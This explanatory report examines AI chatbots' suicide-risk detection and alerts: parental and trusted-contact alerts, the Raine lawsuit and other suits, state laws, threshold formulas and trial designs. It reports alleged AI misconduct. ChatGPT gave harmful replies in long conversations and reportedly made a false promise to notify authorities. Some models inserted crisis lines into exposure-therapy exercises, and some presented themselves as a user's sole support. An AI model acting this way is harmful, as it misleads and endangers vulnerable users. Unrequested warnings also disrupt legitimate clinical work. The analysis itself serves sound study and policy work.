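The law often lets parents decide on a child's behalf. Under the GDPR, for example, a child below a certain age can't consent to an online service's use of their data without a parent. The age in Ireland is 16, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, and companies must make reasonable efforts to check that the permission comes from a parent. But a parent's permission doesn't make a 15-year-old willing to speak openly. The Pennsylvania researchers got formal consent from parents and agreement from the adolescents themselves. A platform could do the same before it switches on alerts.

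Most parents in that study trusted their child's therapist to judge when to tell them about a warning, even though their children had recently been suicidal and they had more reason than most to insist on seeing everything. They did want a clear procedure for real danger. Alerts from OpenAI and Meta go straight to the parent rather than through a clinician who knows the child.

The clinicians worried they would be liable for alerts arriving at all hours. Some also thought adolescents would be less willing to take part if the alerts went to parents instead. They agreed on a design that alerts the adolescent first, with steps from their own safety plan, and shows the clinician trends over time. One compared it to a person with diabetes checking their blood sugar. An adolescent in acute danger might ignore the alert, so the system would still need a way to reach an adult quickly.

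The adolescents thought that younger children need more protection, and Biernesser and colleagues recommend matching monitoring to a young person's maturity and level of risk. Saltz and Leibowicz list as an open question whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should get the same safeguards. OpenAI currently sets the cutoff at 18. Once users turn 18, nobody gets an alert unless they have named a contact, even if their risk has not changed.

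## What laws and lawsuits push platforms to do

OpenAI set the cutoff at 18 itself, and American law leaves most such decisions to the companies. Until New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, no state required companion chatbot companies in general to have a plan for users who mention suicide. Families and state attorneys general have sued, arguing that a company able to detect a suicidal user must act on what it finds.

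### The legal starting point

In the United States, someone who sees a stranger in danger generally has no legal duty to help. Therapists do have a duty of care to their patients, and anyone who starts to help must not do it so carelessly that the person ends up worse off. A platform isn't a therapist, but a company that offers alerts has arguably started to help. If Dana's sister stopped checking in because she trusted OpenAI to notify her, and no notice came, the family could argue that OpenAI had started to help and carelessly left Dana worse off.

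Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post. Lawyers dispute whether it protects chatbots, because the company's own software writes the replies.

Families mostly sue for negligence or strict product liability. For negligence, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a defective design can be enough, even if the company was careful. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. With either claim, the family also has to prove that the company's conduct or product caused the death, which is difficult because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with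 some exceptions.

Strict liability applies to products but not to services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, says some people call the product rules "highly punitive". In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most claims over another teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits, according to AI Productivity, but a settlement sets no precedent.

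### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They want damages and changes to ChatGPT, including age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

That October, the family added the claim that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards before Adam's death, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* describes 2022 OpenAI guidelines that told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyers say OpenAI did this to keep users engaged. But clinicians warn against abandoning someone who mentions suicide, so staying in the conversation isn't in itself evidence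 of a bad motive. The stronger allegation is that ChatGPT gave harmful replies when it continued the conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family quoted his chats selectively and left out context about his mental health. In its answer to the suit, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

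| Case | Who sued, and when | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine's parents, August 2025 | One of the coordinated California suits |
| Coordinated California suits | Families and users, from August 2025 | 33 suits before one San Francisco judge on 1 December 2026 |
| Florida | The state's attorney general, June 2026 | Back in state court since September, with a request for a temporary injunction |
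| Eight other states | Their attorneys general, October 2026 | Separate suits in eight state courts |

MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to coordinate the first 12 suits. Not all of them seem to be about deaths, although MLex calls them all wrongful death suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the cases, five of them about deaths, including the deaths of two minors. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still central by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

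Florida accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

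Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. A company can reduce its risk of such claims by making the product safer or by promising less.

### What OpenAI allegedly detected

The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory also held his age. Yet the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, and the lawyers say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

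By April he was exchanging more than 300 chats a day with ChatGPT, according to the complaint, so only about one in 100 was flagged. A reviewer who saw a single message might have missed the danger, but the weekly count of flagged messages would have been alarming. This is a strong argument for looking at an account over time.

The figures are weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. The lawyers present the scores as OpenAI's own records. If the scores came from running the chats through OpenAI's public moderation service after his death, they show what the software could detect, but not whether it flagged the chats to OpenAI at the time. A jury also looks at one user already knowing that he died, while OpenAI has to identify such users among the estimated 1.5 million a week who show explicit signs of risk.

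Other plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of failing to tell anyone:

- In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers allege that OpenAI stored and profiled everything a user wrote but never alerted her family or a crisis service. Storing messages isn't the same as recognising danger in them, so the family would still need to show what the software detected.
- Florida's attorney general cites another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT promised to report a man's suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and then didn't. OpenAI had no practice of reporting self-harm to the police, so that promise, if ChatGPT made it, was false.
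- A father in Lebanon says ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his 15-year-old son expressed suicidal thoughts, Focal News reports.

### California, New York and the 2026 state laws

New York's law covers AI companions, meaning systems that simulate an ongoing human-like relationship with a user. The company must have a protocol for possible suicidal ideation or self-harm, including a message that refers the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies don't have to report anything about flags or outcomes.

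California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on referrals and requires companies to publish details of their protocol. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may well include ChatGPT. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for suicidal ideation. They must also measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", which the law doesn't define.

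SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Later plaintiffs can also cite it in ordinary negligence cases, as four of the eight California suits described in the coordination motion do with other statutes when they argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke the law.

Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in early 2026. Both take effect in January 2027 and require a protocol for suicidal ideation and a yearly count of crisis referrals.

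All four laws cover chatbots. They don't require Meta to report what happened after its 19,000 emergency referrals over posts, or school software companies to report how many of their alerts were wrong.

### The FTC's inquiry and the question of medical devices

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such an order can make a company disclose figures it already keeps, but not its number of false alarms if it has never counted them.

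Regulating these systems as medical devices would require much more of platforms. Under federal law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing a condition or treating or preventing a disease. Software sold to diagnose depression clearly falls under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A general chatbot that shows a helpline number probably doesn't, and a system that rates a person's suicide risk and alerts others is somewhere in between. In November 2025, the FDA held a meeting of outside advisers on mental health devices that use generative AI.

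The argument for regulating suicide risk detection systems as medical devices is that they perform something close to clinical judgement, so their makers should have to show that they do it well enough. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to. For a detection system, these could include harm to someone during a needless police visit or to someone the software failed to flag.

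The objection to requiring FDA review is that it is slow and chatbot companies change their models often. A company might remove its detection system to avoid review, or keep it but describe it vaguely as a safety feature. The FDA could reduce these problems by regulating only systems that contact someone other than the user, and not those that only show a helpline banner.

| Rule | What it makes a company count |
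|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | Crisis referrals issued each year, from the 2027 report |
| Washington and Oregon laws | Crisis referrals issued each year |
| FTC inquiry | Nothing new, though the company must disclose measurements the FTC asks for |
| FDA device rules, if they applied | Usually test performance, plus deaths and serious injuries linked to the device |

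### Why a company may escalate too readily

A family that loses a child after months of flagged messages can bring a large claim, and almost anyone can see what the company might have done differently. A person wrongly flagged has a much weaker case. They might lose a night's sleep, a sister's trust or a few days to a hospital stay. Those losses are real but hard to value in money, and suing would mean discussing them in public. The person might also not know that a software flag led to them.

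The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, lets the companies it covers give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. SB 243 lets people sue a company that lacks the required protocol, but it sets no limit on false alarms. Both laws give a company's lawyers more reason to prefer a low threshold for flagging users, even where most of the people flagged would be better off left alone.

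Legal pressure doesn't always change a platform's policy. OpenAI has faced lawsuits for more than a year but has kept its policy of not reporting suicidal adults to the police. Police reports are expensive to review and unpopular with users who value privacy. Alerting a parent costs less and also shifts some of the responsibility to the family, since the company can later say it told them. Golin made a similar complaint about Meta's alerts.

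People can also sue over being monitored, and a class action makes small claims worth bringing by combining them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users proposed one in September 2026 over "strangers" at outside companies reading private chats. The suit concerns who reads the chats and what OpenAI told users, not harm from a mistaken alert. If it succeeds, OpenAI might give users clearer notice or use fewer human reviewers. Having fewer reviewers could let more false alarms through.

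### Why a company may prefer not to look

Negligence depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. In a suit over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company would have a harder time making a similar argument about a suicide if its own software had flagged 377 messages. Evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages.

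Testing creates the same problem. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation service detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy as evidence that the company could have acted. They also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in longer conversations. The longer tests were more realistic, and OpenAI was right to publish the results, but doing so gave the lawyers useful evidence. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to test or publish less.

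Strict product liability weakens this incentive not to look. If a design is defective because it lacks reasonable detection, the company can be liable even if it didn't know a user was at risk. The strength of the incentive therefore depends partly on whether platforms count as products or services. The state laws also weaken it, since a company can't comply with a referral rule without some way to recognise when a user needs a referral.

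But a company can satisfy that rule with very little detection. California requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation. A company could read this to mean explicit statements only, and a word list would catch many of those. Dana's two sentences would not trigger a referral, and the company could argue that it had followed the law.

### When a standard message is enough

The referral rules barely cover what the chatbot does besides giving the number. A company can show the same message every time and let the chatbot keep replying as before. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A yearly report of referrals might count each of those messages as compliance, even though he died and his parents say other replies made things worse.

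The count is also hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each report 500,000 referrals. One showed a single banner to each of 500,000 people, most of them joking or writing fiction, while the other showed 50 banners each to 10,000 people in serious distress. Neither has to report how many people contacted a helpline. If a company's total doubled the next year, that could mean more distress, better detection or more false alarms.

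Such a count is still useful because a company that reports almost no referrals would have to explain why. But it could become a proxy measure. A company can raise the number quickly by lowering its threshold, then cite it in court as evidence of reasonable care. Following a statute usually isn't a complete defence, but it may persuade a jury.

### The case that lawsuits brought in better safeguards

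Plaintiffs' lawyers can reply that companies did very little about many of these risks until someone sued. The dates give them some support.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | Press coverage of Raine and other deaths | OpenAI sets out a 120-day plan on 2 September and starts parental controls by the end of the month |
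| February 2026 | Meta is defending two trials over harm to children | Meta announces Instagram's alerts to parents |
| May 2026 | OpenAI faces a growing group of California suits | OpenAI starts Trusted Contact |
| July 2026 | Thousands of families, school districts and government bodies have sued social media companies | Meta starts alerts for chats with Meta AI |

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the suit and OpenAI's post on the day they appeared. Golin told Ortutay that Instagram was "clearly making this move now" because Meta was on trial. A week after the Raines sued, Axios reported that OpenAI said its work was already under way.

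Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI could hardly have designed the safeguards in a day, but it could have decided that day to announce them. A lawsuit can also speed up a project already under way or get it more staff. Trusted Contact launched about eight months after OpenAI's first plans for it, so it looks less like a hurried reaction than the August post does.

Timing alone isn't enough to establish whether a lawsuit prompted a safeguard, partly because there have been so many suits. The 33 coordinated cases average about one every two weeks between the Raines' suit and December 2026. Lawyers filed some of them in batches, but a company that launched a safeguard on a random date would still often have been sued shortly before.

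Evidence that a lawsuit influenced a company is stronger when the company builds what the plaintiffs asked for. The Raines' lawsuit asked OpenAI for parental controls, and the company introduced them about five weeks later. But Character.AI had launched similar controls in March 2025, so OpenAI already had an example to follow. Character.AI was facing lawsuits by then, which suggests that a case against one company may influence others. The Raines also asked OpenAI to end conversations about suicide methods automatically, which it didn't do.

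Internal documents could show when a project started, who asked for more staff and whether anyone mentioned a lawsuit. Plaintiffs can demand these documents before trial, which is a benefit of litigation whatever the verdict, though a settlement can keep unreleased ones private. The Raines' complaint already describes how self-harm scores changed over one person's conversations in more detail than anything OpenAI has published.

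Even if the lawsuits led to the safeguards, the safeguards may not work. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents within weeks of the first suit, but a year later outside testers could barely get ChatGPT to send one.

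## How to state an objective that serves the person flagged

OpenAI's parent alerts succeeded if the objective was to offer alerts, but perhaps not if it was to get help to teenagers in danger. Companies rarely publish an objective for these systems, so the best guide to their aims is what they measure.

### What companies count

Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains that its engineers combined several classifiers "to maximize recall" (also called sensitivity). They also tried to limit false positives so that reviewers could get help to people quickly. That is a good reason, but it accounts only for reviewers' time, not for how a false alarm might harm the person flagged.

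OpenAI mostly scores ChatGPT's replies against its own standards. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on prompts about intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between two versions of the model, but warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Participants at the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

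All of these are proxy measures, and a company can improve any of them while the people it flags fare worse.

| What the company counts | How the number can improve | How flagged people can fare worse |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | The company lowers the threshold | More needless alerts, and a longer wait for people in danger |
| Banners shown | A banner follows every message | People stop reading it or feel brushed off |
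| Response time | Reviewers skim the conversation | More mistaken notices to relatives |
| Replies that meet the company's standard | Engineers train the model on cases like those in the test | Conversations unlike the test go wrong, and nobody notices |
| Incidents avoided | Users learn not to mention suicide | People go through a crisis alone |

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) show how much a proxy can miss. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, so a company that counted referrals would have scored perfectly.

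Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. Neither approach is clearly right. After the change of subject, Gemini asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely suggested turning to anyone else. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging the user to get help asked what was getting in the way, though the Koko trial found that people have specific reasons for not seeking help.

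In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one persisted for less time. They acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and they tested the models without the banners and extra instructions that consumer apps may add.

Some referrals are mistakes. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports 274 cases in which models inserted crisis lines into controlled exercises from exposure therapy, where a patient deliberately recalls a trauma to learn that the distress is bearable. If the objective were to maximize referrals, all 274 would count as successes.

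### When a response does more good than harm

A better objective weighs how much a response helps the flagged person against how much it harms them. Doctors already make this kind of judgement. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains, a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

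Let p be the chance that a person is in danger, b the net benefit of acting when they are, and c the harm of acting when they are not. On average, acting is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × c

compared with doing nothing. This is positive when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, so the company should act when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace this rule to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1 ÷ (1 + b/c). Both forms give the same answer, but this one makes clear that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

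If a helpline banner has a benefit of 50 and a harm of 1, its threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A police visit with the same benefit but a harm of 20 has a threshold of 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. These values are invented, but even the hospital algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed would fall short of 29%, since at most 17% of their flags in cohort studies were correct.

The benefit depends on how well the response works. Suppose a response prevents one attempt in five and, for everyone who receives it, the intrusion is a hundredth as bad as an attempt. Then b is 0.20 − 0.01, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 5%. If the response prevents only one attempt in ten, the threshold doubles to 10%. So a company that doesn't know whether its response works can't know where to set the threshold.

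Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the benefit. If p is the chance of an attempt, b is the benefit to someone who would otherwise attempt suicide. But if p is the chance that someone has a plan, b has to be the average benefit across everyone with a plan, including the many who would never act on it.

The evidence on force and involuntary hospital stays suggests that a police visit could also harm people who really are in danger. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists "paradoxical increases in suicide risk" among the dangers of these systems. In some countries attempting suicide is a crime, so a visit could end in prosecution. If a visit does more harm than good even to people in danger, b is negative and no value of p justifies the visit.

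Software that applied the formula without checking for this could do the opposite of what its designers intended. If b is −30 and c is 20, the threshold is −2. Every probability is above that, so the software would send the police to everyone.

### When the company uses its own costs

The rule also works with the harms of the two possible errors. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so a patient should have the procedure if their risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

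A company could use the same calculation to minimize harm to itself. Suppose it assigns a harm of 50 to a missed case, because of lawsuits and bad press, and 0.1 to a false alarm. The threshold falls to 0.1 ÷ 50.1, or 0.2%, regardless of how the response affects the user. The table applies both sets of values to 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of being in danger.

| Response and values used | Gain from the 50 in danger | Loss from the other 950 | Result |
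|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, users' values | 2,500 | 950 | +1,550 |
| Police visit, users' values | 2,500 | 19,000 | −16,500 |
| Police visit, company's costs | 2,500 | 95 | +2,405 |

The company and its users would agree about the banner but not about the police.

Fear of liability can also make a company do too little. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots offer only a standard referral because their developers would be blamed if a supportive conversation went wrong. Several of the researchers have worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots and could benefit from the legal protection they propose for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Their argument is still plausible, because a company that counts only its own costs will favour responses that pass responsibility to someone else.

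### A separate threshold for each response

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a prediction model often has no single best threshold, because the right one depends on how people respond to a flag. They cite an economic study of American primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up calls would be worth its cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients were correctly predicted to attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, would need 1.7%. Patients can decline either, unlike a police visit, so these figures are little help in deciding when to send police.

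The invented platform with 100 million users shows why engineers need to tune detection and response together. The system's net benefit is the number of people in danger whom it flags, minus c ÷ b for each false flag. That ratio is 0.02 for a banner and 0.4 for a police visit.

| System | Net benefit of banners | Net benefit of police visits |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 99%, no review | −11,000 | −391,000 |
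| Specificity 99.9%, no review | +7,000 | −31,000 |
| Specificity 99.9%, independent reviewer | +7,100 | +5,200 |
| Specificity 99.9%, reviewer who shares the software's mistakes | +6,400 | −8,800 |

Human review makes little difference to the banners, but police visits do more good than harm only if the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. Even then, the net benefit is an average, and some of the people flagged would have a chance of danger well below 29%. The company should leave the police out of those cases.

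The first result for banners looks worse than it should because the table counts only people who would attempt suicide that week. A banner can also help someone who is in distress but would not make an attempt. The system should therefore look for distress when deciding whom to show a banner, since distress is much more common than suicide attempts.

The rule also needs a real probability, and Dana's score of 0.74 doesn't mean a 74% chance of danger. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30 in 100 of the people given a 30% chance turn out to be in danger. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked calibration. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that adding a constant error to the probability has the same effect as moving the threshold, and that the expected loss grows with the error. If software overstates everyone's risk by 20 percentage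 points, a company that means to call the police when the risk is above 29% will call them when the true risk is above 9%.

### The least intrusive response first

If a banner and a police visit both had a benefit of 50, the banner would always be the better choice, since it would do as much good with less harm. A visit makes sense only if it achieves something a milder response wouldn't, so the company should compare it with the best milder option rather than with doing nothing.

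Suppose telling Dana's sister has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 5. Sending the police instead would add 10 to the benefit and 15 to the harm, so the threshold for choosing the police is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Without a sister to call, it would be 29%. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly suggest that a clinician might set a higher threshold for admission when a patient has good social support.

Asking a question is milder still, and the answer can change the estimated probability of danger. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system that seeks clarification of hopeless or ambiguous statements before any decision to escalate. Say Dana has a 10% chance of being in danger, and 80% of people in danger would say yes to a direct question, compared with 5% of everyone else. A yes from Dana would raise the chance to 64%, while a no would lower it to about 2.3%, which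 is too low to justify involving other people but just high enough to justify showing a banner. The answer is much less informative if Dana expects a yes to bring the police.

Kim (2026), in *SLIP & ETHICS*, describes a Korean journaling app with graded responses. The app can do nothing, check in gently, or show crisis resources and alert its staff. Three consecutive days of check-ins trigger the strongest response. This could catch someone who is getting worse, but it could also escalate a false alarm, because software that misreads a gloomy writer one day will probably do so again the next. The evaluation included only 36 real diary entries, of which 32 got no response and four got a check-in. Graded responses also can't help people the software misses, and in tests with invented diaries, the app missed a wish that the next morning would not come.

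### What it means to serve someone

Choosing a value for b or c requires deciding what is good for the user. A company that aimed only at survival, on the grounds that death is permanent and everything else depends on being alive, could justify almost any intrusion that lowered the risk slightly, including hospital stays for thousands of people who were never going to make an attempt.

Wellbeing is a broader aim, which Saltz and Leibowicz regard as the counterpart to preventing harm. They suggest that chatbots could strengthen what protects people, such as friendships, coping skills and reasons for living. But the word is vague enough that a company could claim longer chats improve wellbeing.

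The company could instead follow the user's present wishes, which it can learn by asking. But wishes can change within an hour during a crisis, and they can conflict with each other. For example, someone may write about wanting to die partly in the hope that somebody will stop them.

Or the company could aim for what the person would endorse once the crisis has passed. This accounts for the way a crisis can temporarily change what someone wants, without replacing the user's values with the company's. But the company has to guess what the person would endorse, and it can never ask the people who die. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. That is useful evidence about offers of help, but it doesn't show that they would have welcomed the police.

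The disagreement matters most when someone refuses help. The best argument for overriding a refusal is that suicidal crises usually pass. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that 95% of patients rated as high risk never die by suicide. Briefly interrupting someone who is about to attempt suicide could protect years of life they would later value. This argument doesn't assume the person is irrational, but it supports only a brief intervention that works. The 95% figure also counts against routinely overriding refusals, since many of those patients would presumably have survived without force.

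Kennedy and Ramirez object, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, that anyone who defines "suicide risk" for an algorithm builds in a moral judgement, usually that a wish to die is always irrational and that others should always prevent suicide. People and cultures disagree about this, and some countries permit assisted dying. Software that reads posts can't tell whether a wish to die fits a person's deeper values. By their argument, a global platform would therefore impose one society's view on everyone.

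This is a strong argument against force but a weaker one against offering help. Kennedy and Ramirez say that even "soft-touch" interventions, such as a helpline number that the user can ignore, assume that suicidal wishes are irrational. But people often offer company to someone in pain without first judging that person's reasons. Software also can't tell a settled view from a crisis that will pass by morning, which is a good reason to keep offering help after a refusal. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back, and such a recommendation still leaves the decision to the user.

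The threshold rule can account for these differences between people. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment. The 5% threshold in the earlier example would rise to 15% for someone who minded the intrusion three times as much. A user who remembers a frightening hospital stay might choose the higher threshold, while another might want a friend to be told at the first sign of trouble. Users could say in advance which responses they would want, and when, without having to pick a number.

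### A sample objective, tested on three people

A company could write its objective like this:

> For each person we flag, choose the response most likely to leave that person alive and, once the crisis has passed, glad of what we did. Count any harm our response causes, whether or not the flag was correct.

It would also need some constraints:

- Offer help to the user first, and keep the conversation open if they decline it.
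- Contact someone else only if the user agrees, either now or in advance. The exceptions are an attempt that is under way or about to begin, and a child with a credible plan.
- Never alert anyone whom the user has described as dangerous.
- Never help with an attempt, whatever the user's reasons.
- Leave lawsuits, publicity and time spent on the app out of the calculation.

Dana's two sentences trigger a banner and a direct question about suicide. Dana replies that it has been a terrible month but there is no plan. The chatbot keeps talking, asks who would be easiest to tell, and offers to help with a message to Dana's sister. The company contacts nobody. If Dana was hiding a plan, Dana may have died because of this objective, and a company that adopts it has to accept that such deaths will sometimes happen. Alerting a relative about every message like Dana's would also do harm, partly because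 some people would stop confiding in anyone.

Suppose Leo, who is 15, tells a chatbot that he has a suicide plan for the weekend and that his father hits him. His account is linked to his father's, so a standard alert would go to the person he fears. Under the objective, the company can't send that alert, but it can't stay silent either. A reviewer trained in child protection asks Leo which adult he trusts, and he names an aunt. If he had named nobody, the reviewer would have needed to know which local service to call. This takes far more staff time than an automatic email, so a company that counted only its own costs would probably send the email.

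Ruth is 58. Years ago police officers injured her during a welfare check, and in her advance plan she ruled out calling them again. One night she writes that she has started an attempt and wants no help. The company asks the dispatcher for an ambulance and explains her history, but the dispatcher may send officers anyway. Calling gives Ruth the best chance of surviving, though she may never forgive the company. There may be no response that meets the objective of leaving her both alive and glad. The company should decide in advance that survival comes first once an attempt is under way, and tell Ruth so when she writes her plan.

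## Measuring outcomes and overseeing the systems

If an ambulance reaches Ruth and she survives, the company could count her as a life saved. But there are an estimated 20 suicide attempts for every death, so she might well have lived without the call. Nobody can know what would have happened if the company had done nothing, so a count of alerts or rescues can't show that a system does any good. To find out, researchers have to compare people who got one response with similar people who got another.

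Comparing the same people before and after a flag doesn't show whether the flag helped, because people are often flagged at an unusually bad time and many then improve anyway. The REACH VET programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses health records to find the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted suicide risk. Clinicians then review these patients' care and contact them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared the six months before and after patients entered this group. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points. But it also fell by 7 points among patients the same algorithm identified in records from before the programme existed. Dana's messages would probably look calmer a month after a flag too, whatever the company did.

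### Designs that can show an effect

Random assignment is the clearest way to find out whether an intervention helps, and nobody has to go without help. A chatbot company could show every flagged user a banner and randomly offer half of them a chat with a counsellor. The Koko trial was similar, since both groups saw the list of crisis services.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes a trial that compared two kinds of alert. When software flagged a neurology patient, the doctor got either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a note in the patient's chart. Doctors assessed suicide risk after 42% of the pop-ups but only 4% of the notes. Hospital records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days, so the trial does not show whether the additional assessments protect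 patients.

The Vanderbilt team had earlier recorded the software's flags without alerting anyone, and found that one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts. A platform could test a new classifier the same way while its existing one stayed in use.

Measuring outcomes matters because help that seems sensible can do harm. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), researchers randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care, usual care plus outreach from care managers, or usual care plus a short online course in coping with emotions. Over 18 months, 206 people offered the course harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 162 in a usual-care group of almost the same size. The course raised the risk by an estimated 29% (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%), and the outreach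 made no significant difference. Without a comparison group, the health systems would have known only that about 96% of the people offered the course had no recorded self-harm.

Comparing people who accept help with people who refuse it would also have been misleading. According to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, patients who actively declined the programmes had the lowest risk of self-harm, while those who started and stopped within three months had the highest. People probably decline help partly because they need it less.

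Companies often release a feature in some places before others. If they chose the order by lottery, researchers could also measure the feature's effects by comparing early regions with late ones. Meta started Instagram's alerts in four English-speaking countries about six months before the rest of the world, but those countries differ from the others in too many ways for a fair comparison. A lottery among American states would have been more useful, and researchers could have used each state's hospital figures without identifying anyone. But most teenagers never set off an alert, so even a real benefit might be too small to see in a state's total.

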